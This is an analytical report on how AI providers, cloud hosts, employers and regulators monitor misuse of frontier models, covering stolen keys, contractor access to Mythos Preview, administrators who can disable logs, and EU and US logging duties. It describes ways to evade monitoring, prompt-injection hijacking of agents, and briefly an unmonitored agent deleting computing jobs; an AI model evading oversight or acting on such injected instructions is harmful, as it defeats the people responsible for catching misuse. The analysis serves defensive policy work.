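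In an earlier case, the cloud host, Microsoft, noticed the problem first. According to its complaint, it found in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to produce content that broke its rules, and then discovered that the keys were stolen. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four people who had developed tools for a group called Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI service accounts. Information Security Buzz reported that the group modified what the services could do and resold access to people who made harmful material, including non-consensual intimate images.

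Sexual images are much easier to recognise than a cyberattack split into routine tasks, so this success is weak evidence that Microsoft would catch catastrophic misuse. But customers who leave their keys in public places are also unlikely to monitor closely for someone else using them.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic learned of unauthorised access to its models from an outside tip in April 2026. It confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which help prepare training data, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web reported that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, without biological classifiers.

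Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already gone on for two weeks. Responding faster would have made almost no difference, so Anthropic needed to notice sooner.

The contractors didn't get model weights or customer data. thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He would worry most that someone used the model's answers to train another model.

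A news report from the same month, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), may describe the same incident. It relays Bloomberg's account of a handful of people in a private Discord chat who got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web and rud.is don't mention the Discord group in their accounts of the contractors' key, so the incidents could be separate.

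The contractors' case complicates the argument that the developer is the natural monitor. Anthropic ran the models, had logs, and was not prevented from monitoring by any customer's privacy terms, but it still relied on a tip to discover the misuse. The logs then let Anthropic check what the contractors had asked for.

### What an employer knows about an insider

The contractors were insiders of a sort, since they had a legitimate reason to be on the platform. An ordinary employee who misuses a bank's assistant doesn't need to steal access, because the bank has already provided it.

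Identity records link each request to a person, a device and a time. Insider-risk software then combines them with other information that the employer has and the provider doesn't, such as the person's job, recent file downloads and planned leaving date. It compares what someone is doing now with what that person and their colleagues usually do. For example, a question about how the bank approves large transfers is normal from an engineer on the payments team, but more worrying from someone in marketing who resigned yesterday and copied 2,000 files last night.

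For most employees, the bank is better placed than the provider to recognise misuse. But this kind of software works less well on experts. A toxicologist regularly asks about poisons, so one more question about them won't stand out. Someone patient could also change their behaviour slowly enough that each week looks much like the last. The provider's classifiers may be more useful in these cases, because they judge a request regardless of whether it is normal for that person.

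Evidence from workplace fraud suggests that people often catch insiders before software does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers for its 2024 report. Tips uncovered 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audits did, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted a year by the time it was discovered.

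Known incidents at Anthropic fit this pattern fairly well. A tip exposed the contractors, and the company learned of an unmonitored agent because the agent had deleted computing jobs. But these are only a few cases, and companies rarely publish incidents that their monitoring stops early.

Tips may also be less common for AI misuse than for fraud. A colleague might notice missing money or an expensive car, but is unlikely to see what someone types into an assistant at home. Monitoring would then matter more than the fraud figures suggest. The bank still needs records to follow up any tip, and should probably keep them longer than a provider's 30 days. If misuse had gone on for a year, a 30-day store would hold records of about 8% of it.

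### Administrators who can switch off the monitoring

An administrator has the same opportunities for misuse as other employees, and can also change the filters and logs. An administrator who wants to misuse one of the bank's models can exempt it from the guardrail, use it, and then restore the setting. Even an honest administrator has a conflict of interest, because a log that shows a serious mistake may also show who made it.

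A second watcher solves this only if the administrator can't control what the watcher sees. If the bank's security team gets its weekly summary of AI use from the administrator, the administrator can leave out the day of the misuse. The team needs to receive the records automatically, in an account where the administrator has no rights, and it should report to a different manager.

The table gives some checks that a bank could set up or ask its provider for.

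| What an administrator could do | How someone else could find out |
|---|---|
| Turn off Bedrock's invocation log | AWS's record of the change goes automatically to the security team's account |
| Loosen a filter or exempt a model | The change needs a second person's approval |
| Delete or edit stored prompts | The provider compares the records with a running hash |
| Close the provider's alerts without investigating | The provider also sends the alerts to the bank's auditors |
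| Create a key for private use | The finance team matches every key to an approved project |

The second row resembles a control that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights, where rud.is reports that two people must approve access. Requiring two approvals could cause delays during an outage, when an administrator may need to change a setting immediately. The bank could allow emergency changes without prior approval and have someone else review each one the next morning.

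A provider can be a useful second monitor because it doesn't work for the administrator. The bank's staff can't turn off Anthropic's real-time classifiers, for example. This gives a bank a reason to want outside monitoring apart from any duty to protect the public. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), as Wells Fargo's security chief described it in Help Net Security, has this advantage because Anthropic runs the detection. The bank still has to choose carefully who gets the alerts. If they go only to the team that manages the logs, a dishonest member of that team would learn that the provider had noticed the misuse, perhaps before anyone else at the bank did.

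Providers need independent checks too. Anthropic admits its monitoring of its own internal AI use can be disabled in simple ways, which it describes only in the unredacted version of its August report. A staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and according to thezvi none was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also says its protections for model weights aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

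### When the customer's managers approve the misuse

A company's internal checks don't help much if its managers support the misuse. Anthropic's September threat report traces a large network of fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic thinks the agency took different political sides depending on who was paying. Anyone at the agency who reviewed its prompt logs would have seen work that the agency intended to do.

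Anthropic could stop the operation because it could examine the account's activity and connect the sites through their shared hosting. In another case, it started investigating a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. That operation had used Claude to draft contracts requiring its staff to be loyal to Russia, which would have given any employee who objected good reason to keep quiet.

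These campaigns are far less serious than a weapons project, but a front company for one would pose the same problem. It could buy the best guardrail on the market, show an auditor that the guardrail was switched on, and then use a separate account for the weapons work.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud host, and it allows the company to limit or end their access. But Anthropic can't read customers' prompts on Bedrock, so it would depend on AWS, on its own real-time classifiers, or on someone else to discover that a customer was breaking the rules. The classifiers discussed earlier are designed to detect misuse involving weapons, so they wouldn't detect a fake news business.

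### What Microsoft could check about an Israeli military unit

Microsoft has had to investigate a customer without reading its data. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft says it doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

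Microsoft's reviewers examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. They didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised to protect customers' privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, such as that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get under its privacy commitments.

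An earlier Microsoft review, announced in May 2025, found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. It reached a different decision four months later because journalists had told it what to investigate.

Business records and outside information were enough for Microsoft to act, so a host doesn't always need to read a customer's text to enforce its rules. But the Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled anything. And a six-person company working on a pathogen probably wouldn't attract journalists the way a national army does, or have as many people who might talk to them.

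Storage bills are also more useful for detecting mass surveillance than for detecting catastrophic misuse of a model. Years of recorded phone calls take up an enormous amount of space, but a few dozen questions about a virus would hardly affect a customer's bill.

### Users whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers

Anthropic has exempted some trusted users from its biological classifiers since at least May 2025. These users include the life sciences staff and classified government users mentioned earlier. Without exemptions, vaccine researchers and biodefence staff could find the model nearly useless for parts of their work.

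Exempt accounts are valuable to all three kinds of misuser. A thief could steal a scientist's key, a scientist could misuse their own access, or a company could apply for an exemption under false pretences. In its February risk report, Anthropic called exploitation of an exemption unlikely, "though not implausible".

Anthropic has different protections against stolen keys, malicious insiders and customers who misuse the model themselves. Exempt organisations must meet security requirements. Anthropic monitors how they use the model and looks especially for their keys when it searches for leaked ones. In large organisations, it now exempts only employees who can show that they need an exemption. In November 2025, it also began to assess whether an organisation's own activities could substantially increase the overall risk of harm, which vetting individual scientists would not cover.

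The number of exempt users matters even if each one is very trustworthy. If each user has a chance q of misusing the exemption in a given year, or of losing it to someone who does, and there are n users, the chance of at least one such case is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1 in 100,000 and users are independent. The chance is then about 0.3% a year with 300 users and about 9.5% with 10,000. Limiting exemptions to people who need them can therefore reduce the risk a lot, even if Anthropic learns nothing new about anyone's character. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time, so it will have to make each one safer to keep the total risk from rising.

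David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about Mythos. Anthropic had given it to only about 40 companies, but thousands of people there probably had access, so Lindner thought a leak was bound to happen.

Another risk is that an exempt AI agent browsing the internet might read a web page with hidden instructions and start working for an attacker. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give anyone meaningful help with a biological weapon. It reasons that if hijacking agents worked well, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and no large operation of this kind seems to have succeeded.

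Anthropic's September threat report makes this argument less reassuring. Attackers used hidden instructions to steal keys from AI systems, which gave them free computing. Criminals may have chosen this over hijacking agents because it was easier. The report also mentions groups that try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

### Cleared users on classified networks

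For Claude Gov, its service on classified networks, Anthropic relies on the government's vetting. Users need a security clearance and are checked both before and after it is granted. They must also work from approved locations on isolated networks, so a thief couldn't simply use a stolen key from elsewhere.

Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and it notes that millions of Americans have clearances. But clearances are meant to establish whether someone can be trusted with secrets, not whether they need help with dangerous biology. A logistics officer with a Top Secret clearance has no more need for detailed answers about pathogens than a bank clerk does. The government could set its own limits by job, much as Anthropic now does at large companies.

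Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone wasn't enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert who would qualify for an exemption today.

The government has good reasons not to let a private company read classified prompts, so it has to do most of the monitoring itself. It can tie each request to a cleared person, and it has its own insider-threat teams. This should work reasonably well against a rogue official, but much less well if senior officials have ordered a use that someone thinks is wrong.

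### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic and the US Department of War disagree about whether a supplier may limit what the government does with a model. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which limits military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's petition to change the label.

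Anthropic said it excluded fully autonomous weapons because it doesn't think today's models are reliable enough for them, and mass domestic surveillance because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, these exceptions had never affected a government mission.

The reliability argument is the stronger of the two for giving the developer a say. Anthropic has tested its models extensively and may know about failures that a military buyer doesn't, but it has no comparable expertise in deciding which kinds of surveillance a democracy should allow. It can still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, as many companies do.

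The government's main argument is about control. Commanders answer to elected leaders, Congress and the courts, while a supplier answers to its owners. If Anthropic can change or restrict a model the military relies on, it could interfere with a lawful operation it dislikes. Anthropic replied that no mission had been affected, but this doesn't fully address the concern, because the military also has to plan for future missions.

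A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

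This reasoning could affect much more than autonomous weapons. A provider that can suspend an account or update a classifier can also influence how its model works. If that influence is a security risk, the government has a reason to reject monitoring that could catch a thief or a rogue official. The government could avoid some of the problem by running the provider's detector itself and deciding when to install updates, but it would then have to keep the detector current.

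Even if Anthropic had won its two exceptions, it would have had trouble enforcing them, because on a classified network its staff would presumably need the government's permission to check for violations such as mass surveillance. The company would depend largely on what officials told it, or on a leak to the press like the one that prompted Microsoft's review.

An independent government inspector with the right clearance could check the logs without giving a supplier any control over military operations. This would answer the Pentagon's objection better than monitoring by Anthropic would, and protect the public better than an unchecked promise. The inspector would need direct access to the records and protection from dismissal by the officials under investigation.

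## What law and contracts require customers to log, report and open to audit

A bank can log its employees' prompts and have someone read them, but the main AI laws don't yet require it to do either. The EU's rules on logs start in December 2027 and cover uses such as hiring, not weapons or cyberattacks. The EU, California and New York also have laws on catastrophic risk, but these apply to model developers and mostly require them to report harm that has already happened.

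### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose falls within certain sensitive areas. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the match. The article doesn't specify whether a hiring tool's logs must include full prompts and answers.

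The EU AI Act requires both the company that supplies the system and the customer that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 sets this minimum for suppliers, and Article 26 sets it for customers, which the Act calls deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Article 26 also requires the customer to monitor the system and assign competent, trained people to oversee it. If normal use might create a serious risk, the customer must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system. After a serious incident, the customer must tell the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

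The Act comes closest to making a customer look for problems when it requires the customer to monitor the system. But the customer follows the supplier's instructions for monitoring, which for a hiring tool would probably cover errors and bias, and might not cover a recruiter who uses the tool to write malware.

The incident report may also never reach the model's developer, because the Act uses "provider" to mean whoever supplies the finished system. If a software company sells the bank a hiring tool built on Claude, the bank reports to that company, not to Anthropic. If the bank builds the tool itself, it is usually both provider and deployer.

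Financial institutions can comply more easily, because they meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law and keep the logs with their other financial records. Whether those rules would lead anyone to look for AI misuse depends on the institution.

Companies may struggle to meet even the logging duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to supervise what.

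### Delayed until 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

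The duties will also not apply to many older systems. A system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore install a hiring tool in mid-2027 and use it for years without having to keep these logs. Many older systems may lose this exemption if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since suppliers do this often.

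### Why a hiring tool is high-risk and a weapons question isn't

*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks job applicants' backgrounds and sends the employer a risk score. A mistake could unfairly keep someone from getting a job, and such mistakes could be common. This risk is a good reason to require logs, but it has little to do with catastrophic misuse.

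Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier intended. A bank's staff assistant therefore doesn't become high-risk because an employee tries to use it to make pathogens. The list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, but this covers AI that helps keep something like a power grid running safely, not a general chatbot that someone uses to attack the grid.

A bank's assistant that assesses whether individuals should get loans is high-risk under the Act, which covers credit scoring. If employees can also ask it about anything else, the logs the Act requires might happen to record a dangerous question. But the bank could just as easily put the loan work in a separate tool and log only that.

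The EU's 2026 amendments ban companies from supplying AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The amendments list prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A customer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so the ban doesn't require customers to monitor their staff.

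Governments have even fewer duties, because the Act doesn't apply to AI that a state uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers many of the most sensitive private deployments.

### What model developers must report

The Act sets different rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the models' use. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, serious incidents include those caused by someone's use of a model.

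A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, explains one way to comply. The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, gives two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

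California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

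Neither state law requires a bank to log its employees' prompts. California's law also generally doesn't require a developer to report someone who spends three months trying to design a weapon with its model if the developer stops them before anyone gets hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. Governments could therefore learn very little about failed attempts, which would be useful evidence about who is trying to cause harm and how.

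### Whether a provider can report misuse that it can't see

Taken literally, these laws let a provider meet its reporting duties without reading customers' prompts. ALLAI notes that the EU deadline for reporting serious harm runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider that sees less may become aware later, which would also push back its deadline.

Under the code, providers should look for incidents beyond their own logs by watching news reports, research papers and incident databases, and should give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. That could work for a widely reported attack. But the bank doesn't have to use the reporting channel for its general assistant, because Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. A bank also has reasons to keep quiet about a crime by its own employee.

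US law similarly requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. Many search anyway. AWS may block suspected images on Bedrock, have staff review them and report them to the clearing house. It also warns customers that the law may require them to take further steps themselves.

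Without records, a provider's incident report would be much less useful. Suppose a criminal plans an attack on a power company through the bank's account, then waits 60 days before carrying it out. If nothing was flagged, a provider that deletes text after 30 days would no longer have the prompts, and one with zero data retention (ZDR) would never have stored them. Either provider could still report that an attack took place, but would struggle to explain how its model contributed. A customer's log that goes back six months could show exactly what the attacker asked.

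The code's drafters wrote that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost by the time a provider learns of an incident, so providers need to keep track of it beforehand. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm group act legal, draws the same conclusion and adds that, under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may encourage honest reports, though the group isn't sure the principle will hold in practice.

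This is an argument for someone to keep records, and the customer could keep them if its contract required it to hand over the relevant ones after an incident. The provider would then need only the prompts from one investigation rather than everything the bank's staff had typed. But the bank could refuse or might have deleted the records, and a front company certainly would have deleted them.

The duty to reduce systemic risk is probably a stronger legal reason for a provider to monitor use, because it applies before anyone is harmed. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models or order recalls. The Commission could ask OpenAI, for example, how it would notice a weapons project in an account with zero data retention. OpenAI could point to its real-time classifiers,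 and the Commission would have to decide whether these were enough. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which leaves providers some leeway.

### Brokers and hospitals already have to read some records

Some industries have stricter duties that are not specific to AI. US broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves or for clients, must keep many of their business communications for at least three years, and their supervisors must review a selection of them. Since 2021, regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep employees' work-related texts and WhatsApp messages.

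It's less clear whether the rule covers a prompt to an internal assistant. A message that a trader drafts with the assistant and sends to a client is a business communication, but the trader's earlier questions may not be. A cautious firm would keep everything, and many probably do. Reviewers of these records mainly look for insider trading, misleading promises and mistreated clients. They might notice an employee asking about nerve agents, but they aren't trained to recognise a carefully disguised request.

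American healthcare organisations have a similar duty under HIPAA, the law on patient data. They must record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient records, and regularly review audit logs and reports of security incidents. Suppliers that handle this data for them have the same duties. A hospital whose assistant reads patient files must therefore review the assistant's logs as well as store them.

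HIPAA is meant to catch people who look at records they shouldn't see. A nurse who opens a celebrity's file without a reason leaves a clear trace, because the access log shows whose file it was. But a researcher who asks an assistant about a virus may not touch patient data. If the hospital runs a separate research assistant with no patient records in it, HIPAA's duties might not apply there, even though biological misuse seems more likely there.

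These rules show that regulators can make companies read some of their records and punish those that don't. A regulator could use the same approach to make customers check for catastrophic misuse, but it would have to explain what reviewers should look for and find people able to recognise it.

### DORA lets the bank inspect its supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It aims to keep them running when their technology fails or someone attacks it. A bank must detect and record technology incidents and report major ones to its supervisor, usually within 24 hours of noticing them. It could count as a major incident if thieves used a stolen key to disrupt the bank's systems, but probably not if an employee quietly used a working AI assistant to plan an attack on somebody else.

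DORA also requires audit rights when a technology supplier supports a critical or important function at a bank. The contract must let the bank, its auditor and the financial supervisor inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. A bank that uses a model on Bedrock to approve loans may need these rights in its contract with AWS. An assistant that only tidies up employees' emails probably doesn't support a critical or important function.

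DORA lets the bank check its supplier's controls, but it gives AWS and Anthropic no right to check who reads the bank's logs, though a worried provider would want one. That makes sense for a law about resilience, since a failure at AWS could disrupt hundreds of banks at once, while a failure in one bank's logging would hardly affect AWS.

The rights could still be useful against misuse. Nobody noticed for eleven months that Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running on its contractors' traffic. A bank could use its rights to ask its supplier for evidence that the safety checks on the bank's account had been working every month. The supplier might refuse to show anything that revealed other customers' data or the detection rules. DORA lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers, and an independent test report might be enough.

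Financial supervisors can inspect banks and have some power over their cloud hosts. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities put AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on their first list of critical suppliers, which they oversee directly. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on it. A supervisor could therefore compare a bank's records with its cloud host's, which neither company can fully do alone. But supervisors employ experts in banking and technology, so they would need outside help to judge whether a question about a pathogen was dangerous.

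Under the AI Act, the AI Office can inspect companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets it fine a company that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. Most customers that use another company's model remain under national authorities. For example, the AI Office might investigate Microsoft over a product built on Microsoft's own model, while a German authority might investigate a German bank's hiring tool built on another company's model.

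### What the companies ask of customers with reduced monitoring

Contracts could fill some of these gaps, but the published terms rely mostly on customers' assurances. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for their users, but it doesn't specify how long they must keep logs or how often anyone should read them. Its requirements for customers using its new split design are much more specific: they must set up storage that OpenAI's software can search.

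Microsoft asks applicants for modified abuse monitoring on Azure to promise more, using a form which states that the organisation "will implement systems and measures" to ensure that its use follows Microsoft's code of conduct. In a June 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, Eight (2025) wrote that their company wanted to avoid having its data stored for up to 30 days, but they couldn't fill in the form because they didn't know which systems to set up. They also didn't know what risks Microsoft had in mind when it asked them to accept the risks of turning monitoring off.

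A forum moderator suggested content filters, detailed logs, limits on who could use the service, staff training, a way to escalate difficult cases and a written plan for incidents. This is sensible advice, but it isn't part of the contract, and an applicant who didn't ask wouldn't have seen it. The moderator also told Eight that opting out would disable both Microsoft's automated tools and human review, but Microsoft's documentation says some automated checks may continue.

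This applicant's confusion shows how little Microsoft can learn from a signed promise. A company with a full security team and one that has only switched on the default filters could both tick the box honestly, because each might think it had "systems and measures". One case doesn't show that most applicants are confused, though, and a large bank would have lawyers to ask.

AWS relies more on questioning customers after the event. It holds them responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for what comes out, but it doesn't require them to turn on invocation logging. A customer without a log can still answer an enquiry by saying it investigated and found nothing, and AWS may have no stored text to check the answer against.

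Anthropic can withdraw its temporary ZDR arrangement after misuse, but it publishes no minimum standard for how customers under that arrangement should monitor their own staff.

All four companies can restrict a customer's access or withdraw its exemption, but none of their published rules on reduced monitoring mentions a right to inspect the customer's logs. A privately negotiated contract could include such a right. Large software companies often reserve the right to check whether customers have paid for all the copies they use, but counting users is much less sensitive than reading what they typed.

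A supplier can demand more, as card companies do. Their security standard requires merchants to review important security logs every day and keep them for a year. Large merchants must also have an outside assessor check that they comply. Merchants accept this because otherwise they couldn't take cards.

An AI provider could set similar conditions for its most capable models. An assessor could check whether the customer's logs cover every key, whether administrators can delete those logs, and how long staff take to deal with an alert. Most of these checks wouldn't require reading prompts. The assessor could also send a few test requests to see whether anyone notices.

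This is harder for AI. When a merchant's security fails, stolen card numbers soon turn up in fraudulent purchases, and the card companies can often trace them back to the merchant. A secret weapons project may produce no visible harm for years, so nobody would learn that the assessor had missed it. Small companies would also find the cost hard to justify. It would be reasonable to require an audit only from customers who want both the most capable models and less monitoring by the provider.

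### Limits on reading what employees type

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European employers need a legal basis for monitoring employees' prompts, even on systems they own. They may collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. Employees' consent is usually a poor basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Most companies would have to show a legitimate interest, such as security, that outweighs the effect on employees' privacy. They will often also have to formally assess the effects of systematic monitoring before it begins.

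The leading human rights case concerned a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer recorded messages he sent from a work account and then dismissed him for using it privately. The 45-page transcript included messages to his brother and his fiancée. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by 11 to 6. It found that Romania's courts hadn't properly considered whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, whether it had a good enough reason, or whether something less intrusive would have worked.

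The court didn't forbid monitoring. A bank that warns its staff, scans prompts automatically and lets a few trained people read only what the software flags would be in a much better position than one whose managers browse the logs. It would also have a stronger reason to monitor than Bărbulescu's employer had if it were looking for cyberattacks or weapons work rather than personal messages.

But if people may read only flagged prompts, they won't see the misuse that the software misses. Reading an employee's older, unflagged prompts is easier to justify once there is some reason for suspicion. The bank could set rules for this in advance, for example by requiring approval from both the legal and security teams.

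Employees ask an assistant about more private matters than employers may expect, such as an illness, a divorce or whether to join a union. A filter for dangerous chemistry could flag a question about an overdose from someone who needs help. Whoever reviews the flag may then learn something about a colleague that the company had no right to ask about.

In Germany, the works council, which represents a company's employees, usually has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor them. A labour court in Hamburg ruled in 2024 that a council couldn't block the use of ChatGPT through employees' private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they typed there. A company assistant with full logs does let the employer see this, so a German bank may have to negotiate with its works council over who reads them. The bank could end up with shorter retention or fewer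 reviewers than its security team wants.

The AI Act may impose stricter duties on the bank for software that monitors its staff than for the assistant they use. The Act's high-risk employment category includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and software that scores employees for insider risk could fall within it. If it does, the bank would have to tell its workers and their representatives before using it.

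American employers have more freedom to monitor employees than European ones do. Federal law generally lets them monitor their own systems if employees have agreed or there is a business reason. Many companies make new employees sign a notice, and New York requires private employers to give one. A multinational bank may therefore be able to read prompts in its New York office that it couldn't read in Frankfurt without more safeguards. A single worldwide policy would probably have to follow the European rules.

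Data protection law also affects how long the bank can keep its log. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it sets no minimum for a general assistant, so the bank would have to justify the period itself. It could keep a year of records showing who used the assistant and what the filters found, and delete ordinary prompts sooner. Early deletion would protect employees' privacy but make it harder to reconstruct misuse spread over time and across many prompts.

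### Who has to do what

The table covers the main duties. "Supplier" means the company that sells a finished system or service, which may not be the model's developer.

| Rule | Who must keep records | Who must read them | Who must report | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Supplier and customer, for at least six months | Customer must monitor the system but needn't read every entry | Customer, to the supplier and authorities, after a serious incident | Usually national authorities |
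| EU AI Act, most capable models | Provider, for information about incidents | Nobody has to read customers' prompts | Provider, to the AI Office | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No duty to keep customers' prompts | Nobody | Provider, to the state | State authorities, when enforcing the law |
| US broker-dealer rules | Broker-dealer, often for three years | Its supervisors, for a selection | Broker-dealer, for some violations | Financial regulators |
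| HIPAA | Healthcare organisation and suppliers that handle its patient data | The same organisations, regularly | The same organisations, for breaches of patient data | US health department |
| DORA | Bank, for technology incidents | Bank must detect incidents but needn't read prompts | Bank, to its supervisor, for major incidents | Bank may inspect important suppliers; supervisors may inspect both |
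| Published terms for reduced monitoring | Customer, if it uses a split design that relies on its storage; otherwise no set period | Customer is responsible for its users, but with no set review | Customer, when AWS asks or the law requires it | No published right for the provider or cloud host |
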